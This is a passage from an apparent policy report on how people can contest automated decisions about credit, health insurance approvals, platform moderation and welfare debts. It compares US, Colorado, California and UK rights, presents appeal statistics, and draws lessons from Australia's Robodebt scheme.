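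People get more information before the decision than they do in Colorado, including what kinds of data affect the output and what happens if they opt out. Afterwards, they can ask how the system processed their data and what output it produced. A business must either let people opt out of the automated decision or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn it. Some systems that only assess candidates' ability for hiring or admission are exempt from this duty.

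DLA Piper (2026) contrasts this with Colorado, which offers a review but no opt-out. An opt-out would do little for the woman with the namesake, though it sounds stronger because it comes before the decision. At that point she doesn't yet know about the default, and an officer deciding instead of the machine would read the same file. An appeal lets her send the letter. An opt-out is more useful to someone who distrusts the model itself, such as an applicant who thinks it penalises parental leave.

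A borrower who is refused a bank loan in California will probably have to rely on federal credit law, because the privacy act exempts personal information governed by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That includes most of what a bank collects from someone applying for a personal loan. The rules do list lending as a covered decision, and the National Law Review notes that the definition can include credit scoring without real human review, but the exemption still limits their use against banks.

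### The United Kingdom's new Article 22

After leaving the European Union, the United Kingdom kept its own copy of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that copy with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. An organisation no longer needs one of the old article's three exceptions to make an important decision by machine alone. It can use almost any lawful basis for handling data, including its own legitimate interests. The old restrictions remain, in revised form, for sensitive data such as health records.

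A bank therefore no longer has to show that automation is necessary for its loan contracts, but it must have safeguards for every significant decision of this kind. It has to give the applicant information about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she asks, and let her contest the result. She can no longer argue that the bank should not have automated the decision at all. She can still seek to have the default removed and the decision reconsidered, which is probably what she wanted.

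The safeguards apply only if there was no *meaningful human involvement* in the decision, a phrase now in the legislation. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The data protection regulator's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* sets much the same expectations for reviewers as the European guidelines, and adds that they must consider all the available input data. The guidance predates the act, and the regulator put it under review when the act passed.

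The applicant would get the safeguards if the officer enters whatever the screen shows, which would fail this test, but not if the officer studies the file, which would pass. She might lose protection in Colorado for the same reason. She would also have to establish the officer's role without Colorado's presumption. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling, but it does not bind them because it came after the United Kingdom left the European Union.

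British sector rules partly fill this gap. A lender that refuses credit because of information from a credit agency must say so and identify the agency, and the applicant can require the agency to remove or amend a wrong entry. She can also complain to the lender, which normally has eight weeks to reply, and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman can order compensation whether a human or a machine refused the loan. But the ombudsman considers whether the lender treated her fairly and will not usually overrule the lender's commercial judgment about whom to lend to, so a complaint that 0.60 is too cautious would probably fail.

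### A general right or a set procedure

| | US credit law | Colorado | California | UK data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Credit decisions, however made | Decisions in seven fields that an automated output materially influences | Decisions in five fields without real human involvement | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |
| Notice | Reasons, or the right to ask for them, within 30 days of a complete application | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse decision | Before use, with more on request | Information about the decision |
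| Correction | Entries in credit reports | False facts, but not scores or predictions | Personal data, under the general privacy act | Personal data |
| Reviewer | The credit agency and the source of the entry; nobody has to review the refusal | A trained person who can override it | A person who can overturn it, if the business offers appeals | A human, with no further details in the act |
| Time limit | Usually 30 days for a dispute | 45 days for a review | Usually 45 days for a request, extendable to 90 | One month, extendable by two |
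| Enforcement | Regulators and private lawsuits | Attorney general only | Privacy agency and attorney general | Regulator and private lawsuits |

A legislature that writes rules for one kind of decision can specify the likely error, who must correct it, and what happens if nobody can establish the facts. The credit reporting rules do all of this, and a default that cannot be verified is removed from the credit report. An organisation with only a general duty to let people contest decisions can reply that it has reviewed the decision and stands by it.

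General rights can also spread reviewers too thinly. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, warned Colorado that if human review covered routine operational matters as well as dismissals and hiring rejections, fewer resources would be left for people with serious complaints. The risk is real, but Colorado's act already excludes low-stakes and routine decisions.

The case for a general right is that sector rules leave gaps for reasons that have little to do with the harm. In one example from Colorado's August draft, an employer uses software to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. Because the software draws on a report from an outside agency, the other 77 receive notices under federal credit reporting law. In another example, an employer's software uses internal performance scores and recommends against promoting a developer. She may lose as much as any of the 77, but the federal law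 gives her no notice, so she depends on Colorado's law. A general right also covers uses of AI that no legislature has yet thought to regulate, and it can allow review of the decision itself, not only the record.

The woman with the namesake would do best to dispute the default with the credit agency and also ask the bank for a review. If she lived in Colorado and its law were in force, she could do both on the same day. Even if the bank took the full 30 days to notify her and 45 to review the case, she would have an answer 75 days after the refusal. That is too slow for most flat purchases, but the answer would cover the loan as well as her credit record.

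General laws could extend the most useful parts of the credit rules to every field. An organisation that could not verify a disputed fact would have to decide again without it, and people could sue an organisation that ignored them. Colorado's act sets deadlines and shifts the burden of proof, but if the bank never replies to the woman's request for a review, all she can do under the act is complain to the attorney general.

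## Who appeals and what help they need

A right to a review helps only the people who use it, and most people don't. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans for older and disabled Americans as an alternative to the government's Medicare insurance, and patients need advance approval for many of the more expensive treatments. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for approval in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those, or about 380,000. More than 3.6 million denials stood because nobody appealed against them.

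People who don't appeal may agree with the decision, but they may also have given up partway or never known there was anything to challenge. Social media users in the European Union should at least hear about decisions on their own posts. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) explains that the *Digital Services Act* (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to justify each removal or restriction in a statement of reasons. Appeal records don't include people who never learn of a decision, so nobody can count them.

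### A letter about a holiday rental

A person who knows about the decision still needs a reason to suspect a mistake. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the holiday rental interviews mentioned earlier, which explored what people do at this point. The researchers chose seven people with low knowledge of AI, seven with medium and seven with high, and interviewed each online for about an hour in the summer of 2023. Nine of the 21 rented out a home in the Netherlands, seven in Spain, and the rest in Portugal, Germany, the United States and Canada. Nine of the participants were not natives of the country where they rented out a home.

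Participants saw three documents, adapted to their own city:

- A short news item described an AI system that helps officials investigate reports of illegal rentals.
- In a letter, the city warned the participant that it had found their home to be illegally rented. It mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750 and allowed six weeks to object by phone.
- An information sheet covered the system's purpose, data and model, and listed what had raised the participant's score. The street code had added 3.87, for example, and the entry for an anonymous report had added 2.5.

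Yurrita and colleagues sorted the answers into three themes. They call one *cooperation in sense-making*, because participants expected to need other people's help just to understand the letter. Participants wanted to work out whether they had broken the rules, had a licence the city had overlooked, or had not rented out the home at all. All 21 therefore wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of scores didn't help. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one of them said. Some admitted they might not know the rules and would accept a warning if the city gave good reasons for it. Participants questioned the AI system itself only when they imagined they had never rented out the home, since it is hard to prove that something didn't happen.

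What else they could use depended on how much they knew about AI:

| Participants | Information they could act on | What they might contest |
|---|---|---|
| Low knowledge of AI | The reason for the decision | Whether the decision is correct, whether the city has proof, whether its policy and its use of AI are proper |
| Medium knowledge, or high without experience of AI fairness | Also the data | Also bias, discrimination and privacy |
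| High knowledge and experience of AI fairness | Also the model and how the city developed it | Also the weights, the model's reliability and a faulty development process |

Only two of the 21 people worked on AI from a fairness perspective. If a city publishes the details of its model, most of these people would therefore need an expert to help them use the information. Many mentioned asking for legal advice, depending on its cost and the size of the penalty.

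Under the theme of *social support*, participants said that when objecting, they wanted a reviewer who would listen and who knew about AI. A few saw the process as a fight, and many wanted a third party who knew the law, the technology and similar cases, and could ask questions for them. They would generally deal with their own case alone, but thought that disputing the system would take a group. One would try to discredit the system only if others received the same letter, and another imagined a "small nerdy rebellion against the AI system". A group could also compare cases that were wrongly flagged and notice a pattern that no member could see alone.

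Under *distributed responsibility*, participants discussed who should prevent such errors. One said the city should answer for the system even if an outside company had built it, because residents can't know who did what. Others suggested certifying the system beforehand, or a trial period in which it led only to first warnings. But some assumed the data must be good because a public body was using it, an assumption that gives people less reason to look for a mistake.

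A few participants said they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview. Some of them became concerned about the system because they read it. Real recipients would therefore probably raise fewer objections. If these graduates wanted an adviser, someone who struggles with official letters is likely to need one even more.

### After the complaint

The DSA lets social media users in the EU appeal to the platform and also take their case to one of eleven independent *out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) explains that users pay nothing and the platform covers the cost regardless of who wins. The records of these bodies show how people drop out even after deciding to complain.

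Many people who appeal choose the wrong procedure. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 fell within the centre's remit and came with enough information. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, rejected 4,281 of its 8,749 cases as inadmissible, about half of those because they were outside the scope of the law. Eder and Russo work for User Rights. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* (November 2026) lists eligibility and how platforms inform users about these bodies among five problem areas.

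Those who get through then need evidence, which the platform often holds. When someone disputes an account suspension, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. By the end of March 2026, it had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but had obtained the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 of them. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can make a *default decision* in the user's favour. Default decisions made up 72% of its roughly 10,300 decisions.

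A user who wins by default has not had a review, and she may not get her account back, because the decisions aren't binding. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok ended up treating content as User Rights had recommended close to 90% of the time, while Meta's platforms did so around 13% of the time. Complainants got what they had asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok and fewer than 7% at Meta.

Long waits also discourage people. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide, which is a long time for someone who sold her work through her suspended account. A Medicare patient who wins an appeal may have gone without treatment while waiting. Appeal records don't show how many people gave up because they couldn't wait.

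They also don't show how many people stayed silent for fear of retaliation. A refused loan applicant has little to fear from a lender she may never deal with again. But an employee who disputes an AI system's assessment of her work has to complain to the people who will decide her next promotion, and a benefit claimant may worry that objecting will lead to a closer look at her file. The Platform Work Directive requires EU countries to protect workers who complain from dismissal and other adverse treatment. That protection helps only if the worker can show why the platform later gave her less work, which is hard when an algorithm allocates the jobs.

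### Reversals are not errors

These are the most recent rates for the two fields:

| Decisions | Period | Appeals that led to a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage denials, all insurers | 2024 | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage denials, six large insurers | 2025 | 67% |
| Platform decisions, appealed to the platform | First two years of the DSA | 30% |
| Platform decisions, where Appeals Centre Europe saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% |

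The 2025 figure comes from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The 30% figure comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), which counts 165 million appeals.

Neither set of figures measures how well AI systems decide, because both mix AI-supported decisions with others in unknown proportions. KFF mentions that insurers use AI to review requests, but the federal data don't identify the denials in which it played a part. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approve or deny with the help of such technology. Eder and colleagues describe large-scale content moderation as AI-driven but don't give a breakdown either.

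The apparent fall in Medicare Advantage reversals, from 80.7% to 67%, may not be real. The 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by each plan's number of members, not its number of appeals. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members, and one reverses 90 of 100 appealed denials while the other reverses four of ten. Together they reverse 94 of 110, or 85%, but weighting their rates by membership gives 65%.

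The 59% also combines different kinds of dispute. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 63% of cases where the platform had left up a post that someone reported, 52% of cases where it had removed the user's own content, and 35% of the few suspensions the centre could review. With default decisions included, users "won" 88% of cases.

Even when every appeal is decided correctly, the reversal rate is a poor guide to how many of the original decisions were wrong. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them appeal, and the bank correctly reverses 80 of those refusals and correctly upholds the other 20. From the appeals alone, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 8% (80 of 1,000), if the 900 that weren't appealed were all right, to 98% (980 of 1,000), if they were all wrong.

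For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the same calculation gives a range from 9% to 98% of denials. The range could be wider, because a reversal doesn't always correct an error. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the necessary documents. If a doctor forgot to attach a scan and then sent it with the appeal, the insurer may have been right to deny the original request. The upper limit also rises to 100% if reviewers wrongly uphold some denials.

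The evidence is mixed on whether people with strong cases appeal and the rest don't. If so, the truth would be near the lower end. Some figures fit this pattern. In the government's own Medicare programme in 2022, patients and providers appealed against only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. For ambulance transport they appealed against 19.6% and won 26.3%. But among the large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, Kaiser had both the lowest share of denials under appeal (1.6%) and the lowest reversal rate (51.0%). People also fail to appeal because they are ill or don't know how, and neither has much to do with whether the denial was right.

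The reversal rate also depends on the procedure. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested, according to KFF, that this gives insurers a reason to review the first appeal more carefully. In Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act marketplace, which have no automatic outside review, insurers reversed 47% and 43% of appealed denials in 2025. The patients and treatments also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

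A change in the success rate over time is just as ambiguous. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the European Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites figures from HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. In 2024, 24% of HateAid's internal complaints to platforms succeeded, but in 2025 only 7.2% did. The platforms may have made better initial decisions, or they may have stopped reading the complaints properly.

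To narrow the range, the bank has to look at refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose it picks 200 of the 900 at random, sends those applicants their files, asks for corrections, and finds that 20 of the refusals were wrong. That suggests about 90 errors among the 900. Adding the 80 refusals the bank has already reversed gives an estimated error rate of around 17% of all refusals, give or take three percentage points. The bank has to contact the applicants because an auditor who only rereads the files would miss the namesake's default.

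### Advisers, unions and automatic review

An adviser is most useful at the points where people give up without anyone noticing. A debt adviser who has read a hundred refusal letters knows to ask for the file when the reason given is "insufficient score". In Medicare Advantage, a patient's doctor can appeal for them, and the doctor has the medical records and knows what the insurer wants to see. This may partly explain why so many appeals succeed.

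Sometimes a complainant's explanation only needs to reach someone who reads it. User Rights passes the complainant's account to the platform before ruling, and in 35.8% of completed cases the platform then corrected its own decision. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another, so much depends on whether the platform is willing to look again. Meta has agreed to let users who appeal the removal or demotion of a post explain themselves in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* gives the company four months from 30 November 2026 to do so. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, objects that unjustified account suspensions remain a problem.

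Unlike an individual adviser, a union can compare members' cases, pay for an expert and go to court, as the Houston teachers' union did. It can also raise a complaint without naming the worker who noticed the problem, which reduces the risk of retaliation. But a union with a limited budget will sensibly choose disputes that affect many members, so someone with a problem that affects only her, such as mistaken identity, may wait a long time for help.

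The GDPR allows people to authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, as the French Uber drivers did. Such complaints can stop a practice that also harms people who never noticed it, but they are slow, and a fine doesn't compensate the people harmed. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that public bodies could fund independent groups of decision subjects. A city will be tempted to stop funding groups that criticise it, so it should commit the money several years in advance.

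With automatic review, people don't have to decide whether to appeal. Under the Medicare Advantage rule, review is automatic only at the second stage, after the 11.5% have appealed. A bank could go further and have a second officer review every refusal close to its threshold. That might help the applicant who scored 0.56 and whose file is accurate, but it wouldn't help the woman with the namesake unless the officer also sent her the file.

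### Appeals drafted by AI

A language model can explain a refusal letter in plain words, translate it, list the documents worth collecting and write the appeal. For someone who doesn't speak the official language well, this may be the only affordable help. But it can also make mistakes the person won't notice. If an applicant asks a model to appeal against an insufficient credit score, it may write two eloquent pages about the unfairness of credit scoring when she needed one line asking for her file. It may also invent a rule or a fact in a letter that she signs and is responsible for.

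Making appeals easier can also overload reviewers. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 200 of the bank's 1,000 refused applicants appeal, and that 80 of those refusals were mistakes. Reviewers spend 20 minutes on each appeal and find three quarters of the mistakes, so they correct 60. Then a free AI tool makes appealing so easy that all 1,000 applicants appeal, 100 of whom were refused by mistake. With the same staff, reviewers have four minutes for each appeal. If they now find only a fifth of the mistakes, they correct 20, which is 40 fewer than when only 200 people appealed.

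The number of disputes can rise quickly even without such tools. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as in April 2025, and it attributes the high number in March to user groups. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the way platforms pay the dispute bodies rewards quantity over quality. But Appeals Centre Europe and User Rights turned away about half of the cases they received, which suggests that they don't take every case they can.

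If an organisation receives too many AI-drafted appeals, charging a fee or shortening the deadline would mainly deter people with little money or time. Yurrita and colleagues mention chatbots that assist reviewers and methods for detecting insincere objections, provided people still feel heard. Detecting insincerity by style is risky because honest and dishonest applicants can now send the same well-written letter. It would be better to ask for less prose. A form could show the applicant each entry in her file, let her mark the ones she disputes, and leave room for a document and a few sentences. The woman with the namesake, for example, would tick one box and attach the other lender's letter. Reviewers would then have more time for arguments that need human judgment.

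## Obstacles inside organisations

Even in a bank whose staff believe that customers should be able to challenge decisions, the woman with the namesake can tick the right box and attach the right letter, and her challenge can still fail. The bank's records may not show what its officer did with the score. A supplier may hold the model, another department may hold the credit data, and the reviewer's manager may measure only how many cases are closed.

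### A camera car open to dispute

For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues asked civil servants in Amsterdam what stands in the way of contestability. The city uses cars that photograph number plates to check whether drivers have paid for parking. If a driver hasn't paid, an inspector from the company that operates the system looks at four photos to see whether there was a good reason, such as unloading, before the city issues a fine. The driver can see the photos online and has six weeks to appeal.

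The researchers applied their general framework to a more ambitious car, which exists only in a two-minute video. The car looks for rubbish, and the city sends its lorries where the software finds the most. Some people feel watched and avoid the street, the software mistakes other objects for rubbish, and the model goes out of date, so rubbish piles up where no lorry comes. Residents get an explanation, contact the city and discuss the problem with an official, and together they decide what to do. The city then labels the car with its purpose, deletes personal data before the car transmits anything, has a person check the images, and retrains the model regularly. In the video, complaints change the system, which is more than an ordinary appeal does.

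Between May and September 2022, the researchers showed the video to 17 civil servants who worked with AI, and sorted their answers into 13 challenges. Some challenges involved residents, who may not know that an algorithm played a part or may not trust the city enough to complain. Others involved the staff's knowledge. For example, one model scored 0.8 on a measure of how much its outlines overlap the real objects, and colleagues described this as 80% accuracy.

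Ten of the 17 interviewees worked in innovation and research, and most of the systems they discussed were still pilots. The researchers did not interview residents or suppliers. The study is therefore better evidence of how the city works internally than of how often its appeals fail.

### Lost complaints, long contracts and thin files

The civil servants said that the city usually receives complaints but often fails to act on them. A parking complaint may go to a district office, then to parking enforcement, then to an officer on the street. Staff who check a system's outputs can report faults directly to its developers, but residents can't, and the city had no way to retrain a model on residents' corrections. The departments that carry out policy tended to think disputes were not their job. The legal department phones people who have appealed, hears them out, and offers them the chance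 to withdraw. That may be kind, but a withdrawn appeal is less likely to reveal a fault in the system.

Even winning a political argument may not change the software's decisions. When a new council changes its policies after an election, nobody routinely updates the rules in the software to match.

Relying on suppliers also delays changes. When a city buys a service that includes an AI system, it controls the system mainly through the contract, and purchasing managers sometimes neglect to set conditions because they don't think of themselves as buying technology. These contracts typically last three years. If the city realises in the fourth month that residents need better explanations, it may have to wait another 32 months for the next tender. Similarly, the lender in the SCHUFA case could not explain a score that another company had calculated.

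This evidence comes only from customers, and a supplier could fairly reply that it can't rebuild its product for every client. A bank could ask for less, with a contract that requires the supplier to keep old versions of the model, rerun corrected files within days, and hand over the documents that a reviewer or court needs.

Poor records are the easiest of these problems to prevent and among the hardest to repair afterwards. The civil servants wanted case files to include the relevant data and algorithms. Abiri, drawing on work by the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, warns that automated administration can leave records too thin for a court to review. If the bank records only "0.56, refused", a reviewer can't tell whether the officer considered the default, overlooked it or never opened the file. When deciding, the officer would need to spend a minute recording what she saw,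 what she checked and why she agreed, because she may be unable to reconstruct this a year later.

Civil servants also said the city lacked the time and money for much of this. One compared it with freedom of information requests, where the staff who handle them were two years behind.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Building a system in-house gives an organisation more control over it, but this did not prevent the failure of Robodebt, the welfare debt scheme described earlier. Australia's Department of Human Services did its own design work for the scheme, which ran from 2015 to November 2019. The central calculation was a simple division, so the failure could not be blamed on a model too complex to understand. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined how the scheme began and why it lasted, and made 57 recommendations.

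The tax office had records of what employers had paid a person over a year, but her benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights, compared the result with what she had reported, and asked her to disprove any difference.

Suppose a student works full-time for ten fortnights and earns A$1,560 in each. She claims benefit only in the other 16 fortnights of the year, when she earns nothing, and correctly reports no income. Her employer reports A$15,600 to the tax office and gives the whole year as her period of employment.

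| | 10 fortnights at work | 16 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned in each | A$1,560 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes | A$600 | A$600 |

To simplify the real rules, say that a claimant can earn A$150 a fortnight and then loses 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar. The department would calculate that it had overpaid her by

0.5 × (600 − 150) = A$225

in each of the 16 fortnights, or A$3,600 in all. A 10% penalty, which the scheme could also impose, brings the total to A$3,960. She owes nothing.

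Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady earnings. It also works if the employer reports the right ten fortnights and the department averages over those. But many people on benefits have irregular work. According to an article on Austaxpolicy, students are especially likely to be misjudged because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Before Robodebt, staff had to look for proof of a debt. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes how compliance officers used to contact the recipient, examine the file and use their legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients received an income figure for a period and had to go online to explain it. If they didn't, the department raised the debt automatically and could then take repayments out of their benefits or seize their tax refunds.

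The student might need payslips from five years earlier, which she'd had no reason to keep. The department could require her old employer to supply them, but she could only ask. The law placed the burden of proof on the department, but in practice it fell on the student, who had less access to the evidence.

The department had reason to know this would go wrong. The inquiry concluded from the pilot results that about 60% of the planned interventions could be expected to produce probably inaccurate debts.

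### What 431 rulings changed

People who appealed often won. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the inquiry found 431 cases in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had used averaging. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging but did not consider the legal provisions that might have ruled it out. Recipients won this point in 79% of the 545 cases, but the government eventually repaid about 381,000 people, roughly 700 times the number of cases.

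Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that the averaging was unlawful, and made the same ruling four more times that year. The department neither appealed nor stopped the averaging. Carney sat in the tribunal's first tier, which held private hearings and did not publish its decisions. The department had an obvious incentive to accept his rulings, because each defeat affected only one debt, while an appeal to the second tier would have made the dispute public and put the whole scheme at risk.

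Responsibility was also split among the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, and the tax office, which supplied the data. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the inquiry's finding that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions, bringing important ones to senior officials or telling the other department about them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who had run internal reviews admitted never reading a key 2017 ruling against the scheme.

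Carney made his criticism public in a 2018 article. The article and another ruling led the Department of Social Services to seek outside legal advice. In a draft that August, the lawyers concluded that averaging was not permissible. Nobody finalised the draft, and the averaging continued for another 15 months. The inquiry later recommended that departments finalise such advice within three months or record why they had not.

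Some of the failure was deliberate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. In April that year, the Ombudsman decided that the scheme complied with the law. The commission cleared four other people and found too little admissible evidence to prosecute these two. A system for passing tribunal rulings upwards is weak protection against officials who want to hide them, so it's safer for the tribunal to publish them itself.

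Missing records made it harder to establish who was responsible. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had so little direct evidence that it reconstructed much of what had happened from emails and briefing papers.

### Savings that need people to stay silent

Robodebt was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, since having an officer check each debt is expensive.

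In a hypothetical case, an agency demands A$2,000 from each of 1,000 people, 600 of whom owe nothing. If everyone pays, the agency reports savings of A$2 million. If all 600 prove their case, it reports at most A$800,000, minus the cost of hearing them. An official who has promised A$2 million may not realise it, but he can meet that target only if people pay money they don't owe. The finance ministry could remove this incentive by requiring an audit of a random sample of the debts before it counts any savings. The inquiry recommended a milder measure, which was for departments to document their assumptions and show them to the finance department.

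Speed targets can have a similar effect. The inquiry found that senior staff measured Robodebt's success by savings and the number of reviews completed. The reviews were the department's own checks on recipients, not appeals, but the pressure on staff was much the same. A whistle-blower alleged that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already supplied. The department publicly dismissed the claims but introduced a manual check, which the inquiry took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

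There is less direct evidence about people who handle appeals. According to the Ombudsman's 2024 investigation of four agencies, the disability insurance agency aims to resolve 80% of its tribunal cases within nine months. Comcare, which handles workers' compensation, sets targets for the share of cases it moves along within 12 months and the share with a "successful outcome". Applicants benefit from speed too, and Comcare cut its open cases from 805 to 397 in three and a half years. But an agency can meet such targets by settling quickly with everyone who complains, without improving its original decisions. It should also count how many decisions it corrects for other people after losing a case.

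### From one appeal to the rule

Suppose the bank removes the default from the woman's file and approves her loan, but its software still matches debts to customers by name alone. The bank can then make the same mistake about someone else. Abiri wants reviews to offer remedies that fix "both outcomes and rules", but different people usually have the power to change each. A reviewer can reopen a file, while only a manager or developer can change how the bank matches names.

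Alfrink and colleagues used their interviews to build a model of five ways for disputes to feed back into a public system. People can appeal against a decision, take part in developing the software, or help make the policy behind it. In the other two, someone looks for patterns across all the appeals and reports them to the developers or to the policy-makers. Amsterdam had concentrated on individual appeals and participation in development. In Robodebt, individual appeals worked fairly well for the people who reached the tribunal, but nothing connected the results to the policy.

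*Grouping similar appeals* is an easy first step. If reviewers record the fault behind each appeal, the bank will notice when a third customer complains about a stranger's debt. One Amsterdam civil servant thought ten similar complaints should prompt the city to check whether something was wrong. Colleagues warned, however, that wealthier neighbourhoods report more rubbish and so get better service. Repeated complaints are therefore a good reason to investigate, but their number is a poor measure of how many people a fault affects. To estimate that, the organisation also has to sample cases that nobody complained about, as with the bank's refusals.

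If the dispute is about the law, the agency can treat one appeal as a *test case* and pay for the applicant's lawyer, so that the tribunal hears both sides argued well. The Ombudsman found that agencies rarely did this. Australia replaced its tribunal in October 2024. The new one has a panel for significant issues, and most other members must take the panel's decisions into account.

*Suspending the rule* protects people while the question is open. Let *q* be the probability that the rule is unlawful, *H* the harm of continuing if it is, and *D* the cost of pausing if it isn't. By the same reasoning as for the bank's lending threshold, pausing is the better choice when

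*q* > *D* / (*H* + *D*).

If wrongful collection does four times as much harm as delay, the agency should pause once it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rule is unlawful. For debt collection, delay usually does little harm, because a person who really owes money will still owe it in six months. Pausing a tool that detects children in danger could do far more harm, so it may be better to keep the tool and have someone check each result.

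An agency that pauses a system also has to use the pause to examine the right problem. The department paused Robodebt in January 2017 but used the time to fix problems with how recipients experienced the system. It resumed the scheme after a favourable report from the Ombudsman, still using income averaging. For individual disputes, the inquiry recommended that the agency generally stop recovering a debt while it is under review.

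Publishing reversals lets advisers tell the next person that others have won. The new tribunal must publish decisions that its president considers legally significant or important for government policy. This requirement doesn't cover cases the agency settles. Up to 81% of disputes about welfare decisions settle at the second review, and the Ombudsman found that none of the four agencies put much effort into analysing why cases settled. An agency can protect people's privacy and still publish how many cases it settled and why.

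Agencies may not follow tribunal decisions even when they are published. In August 2024 the old tribunal issued a decision that cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating another group of debts. That October the department announced that it would follow its own interpretation of the law. The department may be right, since tribunals make mistakes and sometimes contradict each other. But the Federal Court had said of Robodebt that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding the rulings or appealing against them. When an agency does neither, only the people who appeal benefit from the tribunal's interpretation of the law.

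### Reopening old cases

Organisations object that they can't reopen every past case whenever somebody wins an appeal. Staff who reread old files aren't available for new applicants, evidence disappears, and other people have made plans that depend on the original decisions. Even keeping up with new rulings is a lot of work. Services Australia, which now administers welfare payments, faced 9,068 new tribunal cases between July 2023 and May 2024, or about 190 a week.

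The objection is a sound reason not to reopen everything, but most reversals don't call for that. If a reviewer finds that one applicant's payslip was misread, the bank only has to correct her file. It has to check other files when the reason for the reversal also applies to other people. Sorting rulings this way is feasible even at Services Australia's scale, because one of its branches already analyses each tribunal decision for wider implications.

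Good records then reduce the work. Suppose the bank has refused 40,000 people in five years, and its files show that the software matched 300 of them to a default by name alone. At 20 minutes each, checking the 300 takes 100 hours. If the files don't show how the bank matched each default, it might have to check all 40,000, which would take more than 13,000 hours. It could instead send them all a list of the debts on their files and ask whether any belong to someone else, though some wouldn't reply.

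When the rule itself is unlawful, the organisation may not need to examine individual files. In 2020 the Australian government cancelled every debt it had calculated wholly or partly by averaging income, whether or not the person had appealed. It repaid A$746 million and wrote off A$1.751 billion. This probably forgave some genuine overpayments, but working out who owed money would have meant collecting old payslips from hundreds of thousands of people.

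Waiting made the correction more expensive, because the government kept averaging incomes for nearly three years after Carney's first ruling and later had to undo the resulting debts. In June 2026, a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

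A time limit is reasonable, but it should apply to both sides. Robodebt looked for debts as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, and an agency that can search that far back for money it is owed can also search for its own mistakes. The inquiry recommended restoring a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, and six years would also be a sensible minimum period for reopening them. Some decisions will be impossible to reverse by then. If the bank finds that it wrongly refused someone a mortgage four years ago, she has lost the flat, but the bank can still correct her record, tell her what happened and offer compensation.
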